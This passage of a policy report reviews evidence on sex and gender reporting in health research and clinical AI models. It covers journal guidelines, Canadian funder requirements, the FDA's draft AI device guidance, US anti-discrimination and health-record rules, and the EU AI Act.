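Hallam, Vassallo and colleagues, in *Sex and gender reporting in Australian health and medical research publications*, examined 1,136 articles from ten Australian journals in 2020, using the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which five of the journals required or recommended. Chapman (2026), in *Aus cancer trials still ignore sex and gender data*, reports on a study of 128 Australian cancer trials published between 2014 and 2024. Hângan, Ognean and colleagues (2025), in *Sex and gender reporting in neurosurgical journals*, checked 98 articles against the SAGER guidelines.

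| Research | Gave results by sex or gender | Discussed what sex or gender meant for the results |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in ten Australian journals | 29% (main result) | 17% |
| Australian cancer trials | 10% (all results) | 11% |
| Neurosurgery articles | 16% | 5% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the reviews applied different tests. Hallam and colleagues point out that some criteria were not appropriate for every study, so 100% is not a realistic target.

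Hallam and colleagues found no significant association between a journal's endorsement of the editors' guidelines and any of the criteria they tested. The cancer study also found little difference between journals that did and did not endorse SAGER. After SAGER appeared in 2016, trial reports became more likely to make easy changes, such as using the words "sex" and "gender" correctly and giving women and men separate rows in the table of participants, but the share presenting results by sex fell.

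Despite these comparisons, a standard might work if journals enforced it. The advice on sex is scattered through the editors' long guidelines, and none of the five endorsing journals drew attention to it, so many researchers may never have read it. *Nature*'s compulsory checklist seems to have worked better, at least for basic reporting. An analysis cited in *Raising the bar on sex and gender reporting in research* (2022) found that 52% of studies in *Nature* journals reported sex, compared with 36% in other journals. But few of *Nature*'s articles in 2025 investigated sex in their analyses.

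EASE's *10th anniversary celebrations of the publication of the SAGER guidelines* (2026) acknowledges that many studies still do not separate their data by sex. EASE's next goal is for researchers to access the guidelines two million times, but that count would not show how many researchers follow them.

It is too early to judge the effect of TRIPOD+AI. Reviewers have begun to score papers against it, and scores for fairness are low. Five of the 30 studies in *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes*, a review on oesophageal cancer, considered fairness. Of the nine in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, one fully reported its approach to fairness and six reported nothing about it. Some of these papers may predate the checklist, so the counts are better seen as a baseline.

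The scores may also reveal little specifically about sex, because item 23a combines confidence intervals with subgroup results and reviewers can interpret it differently. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that no study met the item, but it treated the item as being about how stable a model's performance is. No one seems to have counted yet how many data sets follow STANDING Together.

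### What funders require

Funders can influence a study before anyone collects data, when it is still possible to recruit more women or add a question about caregiving. The best evidence that this works comes from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the national health research funder. Haverfield and Tannenbaum (2021), in *A 10-year longitudinal evaluation of science policy interventions*, analysed all 39,390 applications to its main grant competition from 2011 to 2019. The share that reported taking sex into account rose from 22% to 83%, and the share that reported taking gender into account rose from 12% to 33%.

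At first, applicants only had to tick a box, and most ticked "no". The first sharp rise in "yes" answers came after the funder asked those who ticked "no" to justify it. Later, the funder added training and asked reviewers to rate how well each application dealt with sex and gender. In the last competition studied, applications that reviewers rated highly on sex had 1.9 times the odds of funding. This may be partly because strong applicants handle everything well, but it would still give other applicants a reason to pay attention to sex and gender.

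The main weakness of this evidence is that applicants reported their own plans. They could answer "yes" without consequence, and the study did not check whether they later analysed their results by sex. The reviewers were not always thorough either. In a sample of reviews from 2018, a quarter contained no substantive comment on the subject and almost half mostly repeated the application. *Integrating sex and gender into biomedical research requires policy and culture change* cites a 64% rise since 2015 in the number of Canadian publications that account for sex or gender. This may indicate a wider effect, but the number could have risen simply because researchers published more.

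Other countries have gone less far. In the UK, the same article found in 2024 that only one funder, the Medical Research Council, had a policy on sex and gender. The MESSAGE project was drafting a common framework, and more than 30 organisations had publicly supported action. Spain's 2007 equality law requires health authorities to collect and process data in medical records and surveys by sex wherever possible, but it does not require developers to test their models. The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's computer science, does not ask applicants to build sex or gender into their research designs, according to *Twenty years of sex and gender science in health research*.

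### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA could ask for results by sex before a device reaches patients. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what manufacturers should submit. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the draft recommends that manufacturers decide in advance how they will analyse subgroups, which should generally include sex, gender, age, race and ethnicity. It also recommends that they test the device on data from sites that did not supply the training data.

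The draft, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, also recommends evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant groups similarly. Sensitivity figures for women and men would only partly answer that question. The draft includes an example model card (a short standard description of a model) and shows how a manufacturer could put one in a device's public summary. That could help with the lack of public information on performance by sex.

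All of this is advice, and there is no clear sign that the FDA has finalised it. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its second-priority "B-list" for the year to September 2026. In February, Covington's *what fda guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) said companies hoping for a fuller AI policy would have to keep waiting. In June, Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) mentioned final guidance on planned software updates and on cybersecurity, but not this document. The report also calls the agency's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory" in certain cases. A final version might also leave out gender, because President Trump's order later in January 2025 told agencies to use "sex" instead.

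Even a final version would not apply to every model. US law excludes some software that gives recommendations to a health professional who can check the reasons for them. Many simple risk calculators may qualify for this exclusion. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not, so a model that analyses chest X-rays would still need FDA review.

### Rules for hospitals and record systems

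Two other US rules deal with models in use. The first comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule in 2024 applying the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include both a neural network and a formula on paper. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to do two things:

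1. Identify the tools they use that take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
2. Reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

The rule did not ban sex as an input. It also did not require hospitals to measure a tool's accuracy separately in women and men, an obvious way to look for discrimination.

The second rule required companies that sell federally certified electronic health record systems to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, starting in January 2025. These included whether the tool used sex or gender identity as an input, how well its training data represented different groups, and how the developer had tested it for fairness. A doctor could therefore learn that a model did not use sex without finding the original paper. In December 2025, however, the government office responsible for the rule proposed removing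 these requirements to reduce the burden on companies.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. They may process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias. The instructions for a device must describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

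The Act does not set a minimum share of women or require results by sex in every case. The term "sufficiently representative" could lead developers to focus on the proportion of women instead of the number of women with the disease.

These requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028.

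### Could scrutiny lead developers to drop sex?

The Section 1557 rule requires hospitals to look for tools that use sex as an input, which can direct their attention to the wrong tool. The original US liver score put women at a disadvantage without using sex, so a hospital searching this way would have missed it and flagged MELD 3.0, which uses sex to reduce that disadvantage. The general ban on discrimination covers both scores, but a developer might still conclude that leaving sex out is safest.

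When the department proposed the rule in 2022, it responded to this kind of concern by saying it did not intend to prohibit or hinder the use of clinical algorithms. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, and keeping sex in a model could be one way to do that. Critics such as Cirillo and colleagues warn that removing such inputs can make a model less fair. Still, a hospital that is unsure of the law may find it easier to avoid a tool than to defend using it.

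The rule also lists age, which probably weakens the incentive to drop sex. Most clinical risk models use age, so removing sex would not take them off a hospital's list. STANDING Together reduces the incentive further by asking developers to disclose indirect use as well. Developers would then need to explain a network that can infer sex from an ECG, even if sex was not one of its inputs.

To meet a requirement to report results by sex, developers need to know each patient's sex, which gives them a reason to collect that data. The requirement doesn't dictate the model's design, so they can leave sex out of the inputs and still use it to compare the model's errors for women and men. If the errors differ, they have a reason to try adding sex as an input.

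No study seems to have measured which effect is stronger. Teshale and colleagues counted how many cardiovascular models used sex, but their search ended in December 2023, before the Section 1557 rule existed. Repeating the count for models built since May 2025 would show whether developers have started to leave sex out.
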